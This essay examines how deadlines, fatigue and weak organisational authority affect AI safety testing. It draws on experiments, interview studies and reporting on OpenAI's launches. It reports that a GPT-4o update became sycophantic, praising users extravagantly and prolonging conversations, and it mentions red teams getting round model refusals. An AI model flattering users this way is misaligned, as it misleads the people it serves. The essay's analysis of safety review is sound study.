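The best-known experiment on hurry is about helping a stranger. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to record a short talk in the building next door. Some were to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man whom a priest has passed by, and others were to discuss careers for seminary students. An assistant told some students that they were late and should hurry, others to go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

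Darley and Batson analysed only 40 students. Some kind of help was offered by 63% of those with time to spare (5 of 8), 45% of the middle group (10 of 22) and 10% of those who were late (1 of 10). A mistake in the random assignment had put too many students in the middle group. With one helper among ten late students, the true rate for hurried people could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

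The topic of the talk made no significant difference to whether students helped, and some on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. But 53% of the students assigned the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect. It therefore doesn't show that a company's noble mission is useless against a deadline.

The students' later accounts are more useful. Almost all of the hurried ones remembered that the man might have needed help, but often they hadn't realised this while they were near him. Others did realise it and arrived looking anxious. They had kept going because someone was waiting for them, which Darley and Batson describe as "conflict, rather than callousness".

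Unlike passers-by, safety reviewers are paid by the company to look for trouble and usually have a list of tests, so the experiment reveals little about how well they carry out those tests. It is a better guide to what happens when an engineer who is busy with something else sees a model give one strange answer. Looking into it might take an afternoon, and a colleague needs the finished build by lunchtime. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did mention that the flattering version of ChatGPT felt slightly off, but such a vague impression is easy to ignore.

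### Whether hurry makes people lie

A more cynical possibility is that people under pressure notice the fault and lie about it. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) tested whether time pressure makes people dishonest in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*. Students rolled a die under a cup with a small hole in the top, so that only they could see the result, and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a group whose reports average much more than that probably includes some liars.

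In the first experiment, students rolled a die three times and had to report the first roll. The average report was 4.56 with a 20-second limit and 3.87 with no limit. In the second, students rolled only once, and the average report was 4.38 with an eight-second limit and 3.42 with no limit. Each experiment had 72 participants with usable data. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people serve their own interests automatically and need time to overcome the temptation.

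Another team then got different results with a modified version of the task. *Honesty requires time*, a reply in defence of the original finding, argued that the results of three laboratories supported it, but larger experiments have since produced evidence against it. *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports two attempts to repeat the single-roll experiment, both with plans registered in advance. Neither found more cheating under time pressure. The first attempt had 428 participants, and its data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. Because the first attempt tested many people at once, unlike the original, the researchers ran the second with small groups, 297 people in all.

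Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, had 764 people in China do a similar task on their phones. They rigged the first roll so that it never came up six, so everyone could gain by lying and the researchers could see who did. With a 13-second limit, 27% cheated, compared with 25% without a limit. The people without a limit took only 14 seconds on average, against 10 for the others, so the pressure was mild and the study could have missed a modest effect. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018) found the opposite of the original result in a deception game with 1,297 participants, who were more honest when they had to answer quickly.

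There is no good reason, then, to think that hurry alone makes people lie. These games also lasted seconds and involved small sums, whereas a reviewer has days to decide what to put in a report and may have a career to protect. Fear of being the first to admit a problem, as in Repenning and Sterman's "liars' club", may be a stronger motive. A company worried about false test reports should probably examine how it treats people who bring bad news before it examines time pressure.

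### Tiredness

Medicine has better evidence on fatigue, because hospitals have changed doctors' hours and counted the mistakes. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared two schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school. The traditional schedule included regular shifts of 24 hours or more. The new one eliminated those shifts and cut the average week from about 85 hours to about 65. Observers followed the interns continuously, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule an intern was working rated each incident.

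Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 days of patient care on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. The gap was largest for serious diagnostic errors, at 18.6 against 3.3 per 1,000 days. Diagnosis is the part of an intern's job that most resembles safety review, since both involve judging from incomplete signs whether something is wrong.

Sixteen years later, the same approach appeared to backfire. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan and colleagues (2020) reported a trial in six American intensive care units for children. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without long shifts and 79 on the old one. But each doctor looked after more patients on the new schedule, and adjusting for this removed most of the difference. An AI company could make the same mistake if it shortened its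 reviewers' hours without changing its launch schedule.

The traditional interns' 85-hour weeks are close to those that journalists report from AI laboratories, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. An intern who has been awake all night may have to act within minutes, while a reviewer can usually sleep and check the result in the morning. Someone who works 90 hours a week may also still get a short sleep every night. The trials are therefore most relevant to the last night before a launch, when someone has to judge a late test result and can't wait until morning.

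Time pressure may do the most harm to people who are already burned out. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, mention research on nurses that linked time pressure to worse patient safety only when burnout was also high. If the same is true of AI reviewers, a team could handle one rushed launch well but the fourth in a row badly, even with the same deadline.

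### Time pressure in software work

Testing ordinary software is much closer to testing an AI system. Kuutila and colleagues found 102 relevant papers on time pressure in software engineering among 5,414 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. In the experiments they reviewed, the effect varied with the task.

| Task | Result under time pressure |
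|---|---|
| Reviewing a software specification | Slightly fewer defects found, which could be chance, but more per hour |
| Testing a program by hand | Clearly fewer defects per tester, but more per hour |
| Writing database queries | No faster, and fewer correct queries |
| Changing an existing program | 20% quicker if the program had no documentation, no change if it had |
| Choosing software to buy | Faster, with less confidence and less attention to detail |

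Testers probably find more defects per hour under pressure because the easy ones turn up first. The researchers who ran the manual testing experiment suggested having several hurried testers work separately, since each will miss different defects. By combining their results, a company could find about as many defects with 59% less effort, or 71% more with the same effort, though someone would then have to sort out the duplicates.

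This is the best argument in the research for short reviews. It could apply to AI systems with many shallow faults, but not to faults that take longer to find than any single tester has. If a red team needs a week to learn how to get round a model's refusals, ten people with a day each may all stop at the same point. Some work can't be sped up at all. The people writing database queries seemed to have no way to go faster, and an evaluation that needs three days of computing time will still take three days under deadline pressure.

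Moderate pressure can help. According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old idea in psychology, performance improves as people become more alert, up to a point, and then gets worse. A study of 66 software projects found a similar pattern for budget pressure, where some pressure cut the time and effort a project took and too much raised them again. Nobody has measured whether AI reviewers are under too little or too much pressure, but a team that works 90 hours a week is unlikely to be under too little.

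Records from real projects are less consistent than the experiments. One company's rushed projects had no more defects than its others. In another study, of software teams spread over several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. That study measured pressure by the number of tasks under way at once, so a reviewer testing four models at once may be more likely to make mistakes than one with a tight deadline for a single model. Project records are also weaker evidence of cause than experiments, since managers may set the tightest deadlines for the projects they think are easiest.

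Experiments may understate the damage time pressure does, because participants have to do the task, while people at work can skip it. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than any other. Developers interviewed for another study said that under pressure they worked harder but began to leave out code reviews, tests and documentation. For an AI company, the number of planned tests that staff didn't run may be a better warning sign than the quality of the tests they did run.

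Two experiments in the review suggest, contrary to the usual view of haste, that a deadline can help people focus. In one, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personally responsible for doing so. In the other, they were less inclined to continue with a failing software project. However, a researcher who spent 19 months observing a company saw its decision-making board start to dismiss sound objections because the board had come to care more about speed than about getting the answer right. These findings are compatible, since staff may speak up more readily in a hurry while their leaders listen less. In that case, encouraging people to raise concerns would not be enough.

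In the experiment on choosing software, participants searched for information best when they were under time pressure and also had to write down the reasons for their choice. As a precaution, a company could ask reviewers and the executive who approves a launch to write down their reasons too. This would take perhaps an hour, although they might only be justifying a decision they had already made.

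Kuutila and colleagues also conclude that time pressure in software usually comes from errors in estimating how much work a project will take. This cause is more mundane than a race between rivals, and so is its remedy, better planning. Both causes could be present at an AI company, since an executive who fears a competitor has a reason to believe an optimistic schedule.

Software and AI differ mainly in what counts as a fault. Software testers can often compare a program with its specification, but AI reviewers must also decide whether a behaviour is harmful, how often it will occur and whether a filter would stop it. Experience might matter more for that kind of judgement, but the evidence is mixed. Professional accountants improved under time pressure while students got worse, yet in the experiment on changing programs the less knowledgeable participants gained more. The software results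 are a decent guide to how many faults a hurried reviewer will find, but they help little in predicting whether the reviewer will judge the importance of those faults correctly.

### A direct experiment

To measure what hurried reviewers miss, researchers would have to know which faults were present. They could train several versions of an ordinary chatbot, each with six planted faults. Standard tests would reveal two of the faults, two more would appear only in long conversations, and the last two would fall outside what the reviewers were told to check.

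Professional testers would then review the versions with their usual tools. The researchers would randomly give some testers five days and others two and a half. A third group would work in pairs, with two and a half days each and no contact until the end. This would show whether two short reviews work better than one long one that takes the same total time. To study tiredness separately, the researchers could also randomly assign testers to start either straight after a launch sprint or after a fortnight of normal hours.

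Each tester would finish by recommending release, repair or delay, with written reasons. Graders who didn't know the testers' schedules would score the reports. The researchers should register two main measures in advance: the share of serious faults that testers find, and how often testers recommend release despite finding one. Some of Darley and Batson's students didn't recognise the problem, while others recognised it but kept walking. A company would need different remedies for these two failures.

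If 70% of testers found a particular fault in five days and 50% found it in half the time, an experiment that simply compared the two groups would need about 90 testers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each tester review several versions under different conditions would reduce that number.

A company could run a cheaper version of the experiment on its own products by giving a random half of its minor updates three extra days of testing. It would then compare the serious faults reviewers caught before launch with those users found afterwards. Serious faults in minor updates are rare, so this might take a year or more. If reviewers found nothing in the extra days that users would otherwise have found, the company would have a good reason to keep testing windows short for minor updates, though not for a new flagship model.

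## Interview studies of people who do responsible AI work

Academics have interviewed people who do responsible AI work to try to find out whether AI companies give testers a proper chance to look for faults. Experiments can show that hurried testers find fewer faults, but not how companies treat their testers. Responsible AI work means work inside companies on fairness, privacy, safety and other harms of AI products. It overlaps with safety review, though researchers have asked far more often about unfair or unexplained decisions than about dangers such as biological weapons.

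### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They left out papers that only tested a tool and studies whose participants all worked in government or universities. Two of them took notes on the papers, and the whole group then helped sort the notes into themes.

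Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two ran controlled experiments. This research is therefore good evidence of what people in these jobs experience, but weak evidence of what causes it.

More than 120 of the papers, or about three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The count doesn't show how many companies do this or how many reviews were botched, and a paper could qualify because of a few interviewees. The researchers had also read each other's work, so they probably asked about problems they expected to find. Still, the complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025, and so many teams are unlikely to have imagined it.

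Responsible AI staff often work to schedules and budgets set by product teams or model developers. Some have so little time that they check for bias only superficially and skip deeper analyses they know how to do. Leaders tend to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Companies also assign engineers to the main models first, which leaves few for fairness tests, and specialist jobs are often insecure. Some staff make up for missing colleagues by working outside their own roles, which many of the studies link to burnout. Unlike the exhaustion of a launch sprint, this burnout continues after the launch. Others move to better-resourced work, which worsens the shortage.

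The paperwork is often the part of a review that survives pressure to release products. Staff in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, with documents that satisfied a rule and tests that were mostly for show. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay would predict this, because managers can count completed forms.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because more than 120 papers also report that people lack the training to do responsible AI work well, even when it is their job. Balayn and colleagues found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing which ones suited their system, a problem that an extra week of testing would not have done much to solve.

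Startups find responsible AI work harder than large companies do. Crockett and colleagues reported in 2021 that people in small firms saw the point of checking for bias but could do little of it while their firms struggled to survive. This is one of the few comparisons between companies under more and less pressure. Startups also have less money and fewer specialists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of haste.

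Deng and colleagues also found progress. In the early studies, developers discovered bias by accident or discussed it over coffee. Since 2023, many interviewees have described regular fairness tests, specialist jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. The best evidence of a change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

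Most of the other evidence of progress compares different people at different companies. As companies create responsible AI jobs, researchers also find more specialists to interview, which could make the whole industry look more advanced than it is. Practitioners still complain about speed despite better procedures. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners and again heard that organisations put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection.

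Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI products. All nine had written papers of the kind the review covers, so they know the field well but are partly reviewing themselves. Loyalty to an employer probably doesn't explain their main finding, which is unflattering to large technology companies.

### Review as a spare-time activity

In late 2019, often no one was officially responsible for checking an AI product for harm. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. They recruited them through their own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated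 possible bias in models about to go into use.

Most of the organisations acted only when journalists or regulators forced them to. Some employees learned to exploit this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. They had little other leverage. Product teams worked to short deadlines and preferred goals they could reach and measure quickly, and performance reviews ignored responsible AI work. People who had prevented harm had to describe their achievement in terms of clicks, new users or revenue.

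A few organisations had structures that helped, such as internal review boards, a clear way to take a problem to management, consistent rules for releases, and procedures that held teams to their promises. With these in place, an employee doesn't need powerful friends or unusual courage to get a problem fixed. But some interviewees said their organisations had introduced formal incentives that were too rigid and discouraged people from dealing with known ethical problems.

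Rakova and colleagues then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising. A veto that any employee could use would probably also block many harmless products.

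Much of this has since changed. Rakova and colleagues found volunteers doing the work, while the 2026 review describes paid specialists and regular procedures. The workers' weak bargaining position has lasted longer, since many of the new specialists still have to persuade a product team that has its own deadline.

### The personal cost of delaying a launch

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a company hires people to work on ethics but gives them no power. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to these staff and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when the staff's advice would delay a launch.

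Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained their model, when a serious change could mean finding new data or starting again. The product team was then annoyed by the late objections, even though the reviewers hadn't seen the work earlier. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build.

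Product teams also had quarterly targets for revenue or users, and anyone who wanted to slow a product down had to argue against those targets. One intern's job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Safety reviewers who worry about rare disasters would find this standard even harder to meet, because they need to act before there is any damage to measure.

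Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff without formal authority depend on engineers and managers who trust them, and they can lose allies they spent months winning over each time the company reorganises.

All this leaves individual employees to take the risk of raising concerns. Engineers earn promotions by meeting launch dates and improving the company's chosen metrics, so an employee who holds up a launch may harm several careers, including their own. One interviewee said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected he would have to become a whistleblower, without any protection, if a serious fault appeared near a launch. Interviewees thought the burden was heaviest for people from marginalised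 groups, who often cared most about unfairness and had more to lose by complaining.

Some ethics staff avoided the problem by never mentioning ethics and instead offering to help the team make a better product. This worked when the fault also annoyed users, but it is much less likely to work when users love the harmful feature. A small minority of interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this system because review no longer depended on who happened to speak up.

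Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, which may have kept out some of the worst stories. Contented employees may also have seen little reason to take part. The researchers made a small attempt to hear from people outside AI ethics. A director told them that such problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

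### Release first, review later

By 2023, some companies required ethics review as part of a product launch. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July of that year, when teams were rushing to add generative AI to their products. The study's title, *Minimum Viable Ethics*, refers to the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can sell.

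At the more advanced companies, product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results, and named people approved each stage of the release. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and leave slower repairs for later versions. This process, similar to a release gate, usually began as a voluntary service and became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. Because product teams knew the review was coming, they had to think about possible harms in advance.

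Even at a company with well-defined procedures, the launch date could matter more than the review. One scientist helping with a major launch at such a company was told that the product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ethics staff generally had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Fixing a problem can take engineers off the next feature, whereas measuring it rarely disrupts anyone's work. One interviewee's team added a fairness measure to the company's standard testing system, but found it harder to get people to act on the results.

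Several interviewees described a habit of "release and review", in which a company launches a product, watches what happens and repairs it later. This resembles iterative deployment, and some of them defended it. One thought it was fair to release a new technology if the company clearly advertised it as experimental. But interviewees at different companies also said that people inside the company already knew about some of the faults that made headlines after a launch. The case for learning from users is much stronger for unexpected faults than for known ones that nobody had time to fix.

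One company rushed to add a list of blocked words before a public demonstration and broke some of its other systems. In another case, ethics staff wanted to restrict a generative AI product because people could misuse it. The product team refused to limit its most exciting feature but accepted stricter rules elsewhere. Product teams sometimes kept release dates secret from reviewers, and one gave the ethics staff no proper access to the version that customers would use, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its answers.

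The law and public crises reliably gave reviewers more power. A single company lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives. During elections or scandals, ethics staff had to work very fast, yet they had more control over the product than usual. This suggests that haste alone doesn't explain why reviewers lack power. They had more influence when leaders were rushing to fix a fault than when leaders were rushing to launch a product.

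Ahlawat and colleagues note that several of their interviewees had lost their jobs before or after the interviews, which may have made some of them more critical. Not all of the interviewees wanted more authority. Several thought they should provide good information and leave the final decision to product managers, because someone also has to consider cost and usefulness. The 2026 review confirmed that formal procedures have since spread, but it also found that special review boards remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority, so having a procedure still does not ensure that reviewers can stop a launch.

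### When a product team takes over the research

The people who do the original research face a different problem: they may not know how their work is used. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers…*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), who also helped write the 2026 review, interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies in the summer of 2023. Nineteen of the researchers were in the United States. Most of the companies were very large, and the researchers worked on everything from hardware security to computer vision.

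One research team built an image-recognition system that treated gender as strictly male or female. The team wanted to address this before releasing the system, but a product manager pressed them to hurry. Another group developed a system that writes descriptions of images, and wrote a paper about its limitations. By the time the paper came out, the product team had already built the research into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

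Researchers often had little say once a product team adopted their work. One said that "you basically lose control". Another couldn't find out whether a product would use the research, because of confidentiality agreements between teams in the same company. Many concluded that product teams should be responsible for any harm. But some of those teams ignored the researchers' warnings and guidelines, so there might be nobody checking for harm. Rasmussen describes the same danger in systems with layered defences.

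Junior researchers were especially reluctant to speak up. One was working on software that swaps faces in images and worried about how people under 18 might misuse it, but kept quiet to avoid being a "buzz killer" when the manager was so excited. Another said earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged the remaining staff from raising problems with their managers.

However, turning research into products also made some people more careful. One researcher's team had paid little attention to harm while its work was mostly theoretical. Once products started to use that work, the team began to ask what could go wrong. Others saw no need to consider the effects of work that customers would never use. A launch can give researchers a reason to look for harm while taking away the time to do it. Keeping research out of products would remove the deadline, but researchers might then be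 much less concerned about harm.

Some of the researchers' failures came from gaps in knowledge, not deadlines. Of the 25, 23 confused the harm their finished work might do with the ethics of conducting a study, such as protecting participants' privacy. They would need training as well as time. The 2026 review suggests that generative AI has made such gaps worse, because a model that can write almost anything is harder to test than one that only sorts applicants or images.

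### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing, which means adopting ethical principles or review boards mainly to look responsible, without changing what the company does. Many of the interviews don't quite fit this description, because the reviewers were sincere and their procedures were real and sometimes improved a product. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for companies where ethics review exists but loses its influence over decisions as competition increases. Reviewers may have less time, have only an advisory role, or find that responsibility is spread over so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute. Despite the word "suppression", Frimpong's definition doesn't require that anyone intends to silence them.

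The difference matters when choosing a remedy. If a company is only pretending to review its products, outsiders need to expose it or force it to start reviewing properly. If a working review has lost its influence, the company needs to protect the reviewers' time and authority when a rival launches something. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the review ever changed anything. If reviewers delayed or altered one launch in five during a calm year but only one in fifty during a frantic one, that would look like suppression. A review that had never altered a launch would look more like washing. Even these figures could mislead, because a product team that expects a tough review may fix problems beforehand, leaving reviewers little to change.

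Frimpong had no figures of this kind. The study uses public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, including company policies, news reports and statements by staff, and one person did all the coding. Frimpong acknowledges that such documents can't show what happened in private meetings. A bigger problem is that all four companies were under strong competitive pressure and had been involved in public disputes, so there is no calmer company to compare them with. Frimpong found less visible conflict over ethics at Microsoft, but still treated the company as evidence that good procedures don't remove the risk. The theory needs a stricter test if both conflict and its absence count as support for it. Ethics suppression is a useful name for something that many interviewees described, but these four cases don't show how common it is or that competition causes it.

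### Whether pressure is really the cause

The four interview studies contain 102 interviews, but some people may have been interviewed for more than one study, because the field is small and all four studies recruited partly by asking interviewees to suggest other people. The participants are anonymous, so readers can't check for overlap. The wider research is also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues report in one passage that about 80% of papers had American participants and in another that 38% did, and they counted only nine papers with participants from Asia. Employees in countries with stronger job protection might find it less risky to object to a launch.

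Hardly any of this research covers the people who test the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that make predictions or sort things into categories, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Interviews at social media companies can't show whether reviewers at these AI companies have more or less influence than a typical fairness team. They could have more, since their companies' leaders often say that AI could be disastrous and have published rules about when to stop, or less, because competition is fiercer and much more money is involved.

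The most serious gap is that researchers have almost never compared the same work under high and low pressure. Ethics review brings in no obvious revenue and its benefits are hard to measure, so it might be a low priority even at a company with no rivals or deadlines. Interviewees blame the launch date because that is when a manager tells them there is no time, but the manager might have turned the work down for another reason in a quieter month.

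Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company could record how often it approves product updates that exceed its limit on a measure of bias. If this happened much more often in the weeks before a major launch, pressure would be a good explanation, and a longer testing window might help. If it happened just as often all year, changing the schedule would not fix the problem.

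## OpenAI: testimony, insider accounts and the company's replies

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's launches than about any other AI company's. Former staff and directors have testified under oath, more than 40 current and former employees spoke to The New York Times, and the company published its own account of a release that went wrong. These accounts are not a fair sample of its launches, because people resign or call a journalist over releases that worried them, and uneventful reviews rarely make the news.

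### Testimony in the Musk trial

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous newspaper quotation, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers could challenge the witnesses. However, Musk has a competing company, xAI, and his lawyers called witnesses who would help him.

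Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and saw it become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. OpenAI closed its two long-term safety teams in 2024. The Superalignment team had studied how to keep advanced AI under human control, and Campbell's AGI Readiness team had worked on preparing the world for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. About half of Campbell's team left rather than take other jobs at the company, according to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article. Campbell left too, because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

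The closures are well established. Campbell's broader claim that products had displaced research is believable, but it is one employee's impression. Neither team's main job was to test products before launch, so closing them did not necessarily weaken the review of any particular release, but it left OpenAI with fewer people whose job was to think beyond the next release.

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. But she said this computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also thought xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023. She explained that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she trusted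 even less on safety.

The exchange about computing power matters most because it leads to OpenAI's main defence. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman told the court a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. If so, OpenAI might have had no advanced models to study if it had refused to sell anything, and other companies would have built them anyway. That is a good reason to have products, but it doesn't explain why any one product has to be released by a particular date.

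The jury also watched parts of a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, voted to fire Altman and resigned when he returned. McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which other leaders copied Altman's dishonesty, and said the directors had come to doubt what he told them. This matters for safety review because a board can't stop a launch it doesn't know about. But McCauley had been on the losing side of a bitter fight, and she had heard some of what she described from other people, including in an email from fellow director Ilya Sutskever about dozens of pages of examples. Altman told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

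On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for two hours. It found that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. Neither decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Campbell and McCauley were right about the company.

### Launches without the safety board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board is an internal group that reviews models before release. Campbell reportedly testified that GPT-4 had reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before the board reviewed it. In Business Insider's slightly different account, McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the board to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, before its launch in India. The article separately mentions a complaint that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without going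 through OpenAI's safety review. Reporters may have partly mixed up two incidents.

Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* offers other evidence that someone bypassed the board. It summarises a piece in The Atlantic, based on conversations with over 90 past and present staff, which reports that OpenAI's directors had learned of a breach of the board's rules before they fired Altman. The claim that Altman lied about the need for a review is less well supported, because McCauley was a director and not a manager, and may have heard about it second-hand.

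David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors should not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true, so his opinion is not evidence for it. But he is right that a harmless result doesn't excuse a skipped review. None of these accounts mentions anyone harmed by the Indian launch, and according to Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance, a result like that makes people comfortable with skipping the next review.

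### A week for GPT-4o, days for o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic harm, which the company had squeezed into a single week. According to the report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the new model before testing began. One anonymous source said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process."

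OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Futurism also reports the view of an anonymous member of the preparedness team, which tests for the worst dangers. This person agreed that the schedule had been squeezed, but said the team had finished its tests because it had practised them in "dry runs". Afterwards, the team concluded, "Let's not do it again."

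OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer period of testing. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested versions of the model from early March until late June 2024. They had about two months before the launch and continued for more than a month after it, partly because OpenAI released some features, such as the new voice mode, later.

These accounts don't contradict each other, since the week applied to the tests for catastrophic harm and the four months to outside red-teaming. The dry runs count in OpenAI's favour, because a team that has already written and debugged its tests can work much faster when the final model arrives. But a rehearsal on an earlier version can't show how the final one behaves, and a week leaves little time to investigate a strange result. The party proves little, since parties have to be booked in advance, but it does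 suggest that leaders thought a delay was unlikely. A tester who received the invitation might have been reluctant to cause one.

The best evidence that GPT-4o's testing was squeezed is the preparedness team member's admission, because that person was defending the company. Nobody has shown that the squeeze led testers to miss a catastrophic danger in the model. Its best-known fault, flattery, came from later updates.

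By April 2025, OpenAI had apparently cut testing time further. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while the testers of a new model, o3, had only days. Sources attributed the change to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, and some said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper about the short deadlines.

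OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain much of the difference in testing time. In 2022 OpenAI's staff had to work out how to test GPT-4 while they were testing it, but by 2025 they had tests they could reuse. A fairer comparison would count the hours that skilled people spent examining each model, but OpenAI hasn't published those figures. Automated tests also save the least time on faults that nobody has thought to test for, and outside testers are most useful for finding those faults. Eight people agreed about the deadlines, which is enough to make that part of their account credible, but people willing to talk to a reporter may not represent most testers.

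### The update that flattered users

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and others concerned the model's memory and how current its information was. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

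Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on a small share of users. The version that won was called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

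The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

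OpenAI launched the update anyway, because the trial users had liked it, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

The published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had only a vague feeling and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the team had identified the fault but lost the argument. The channel's messages would settle how clear the warning was, but only OpenAI can publish them.

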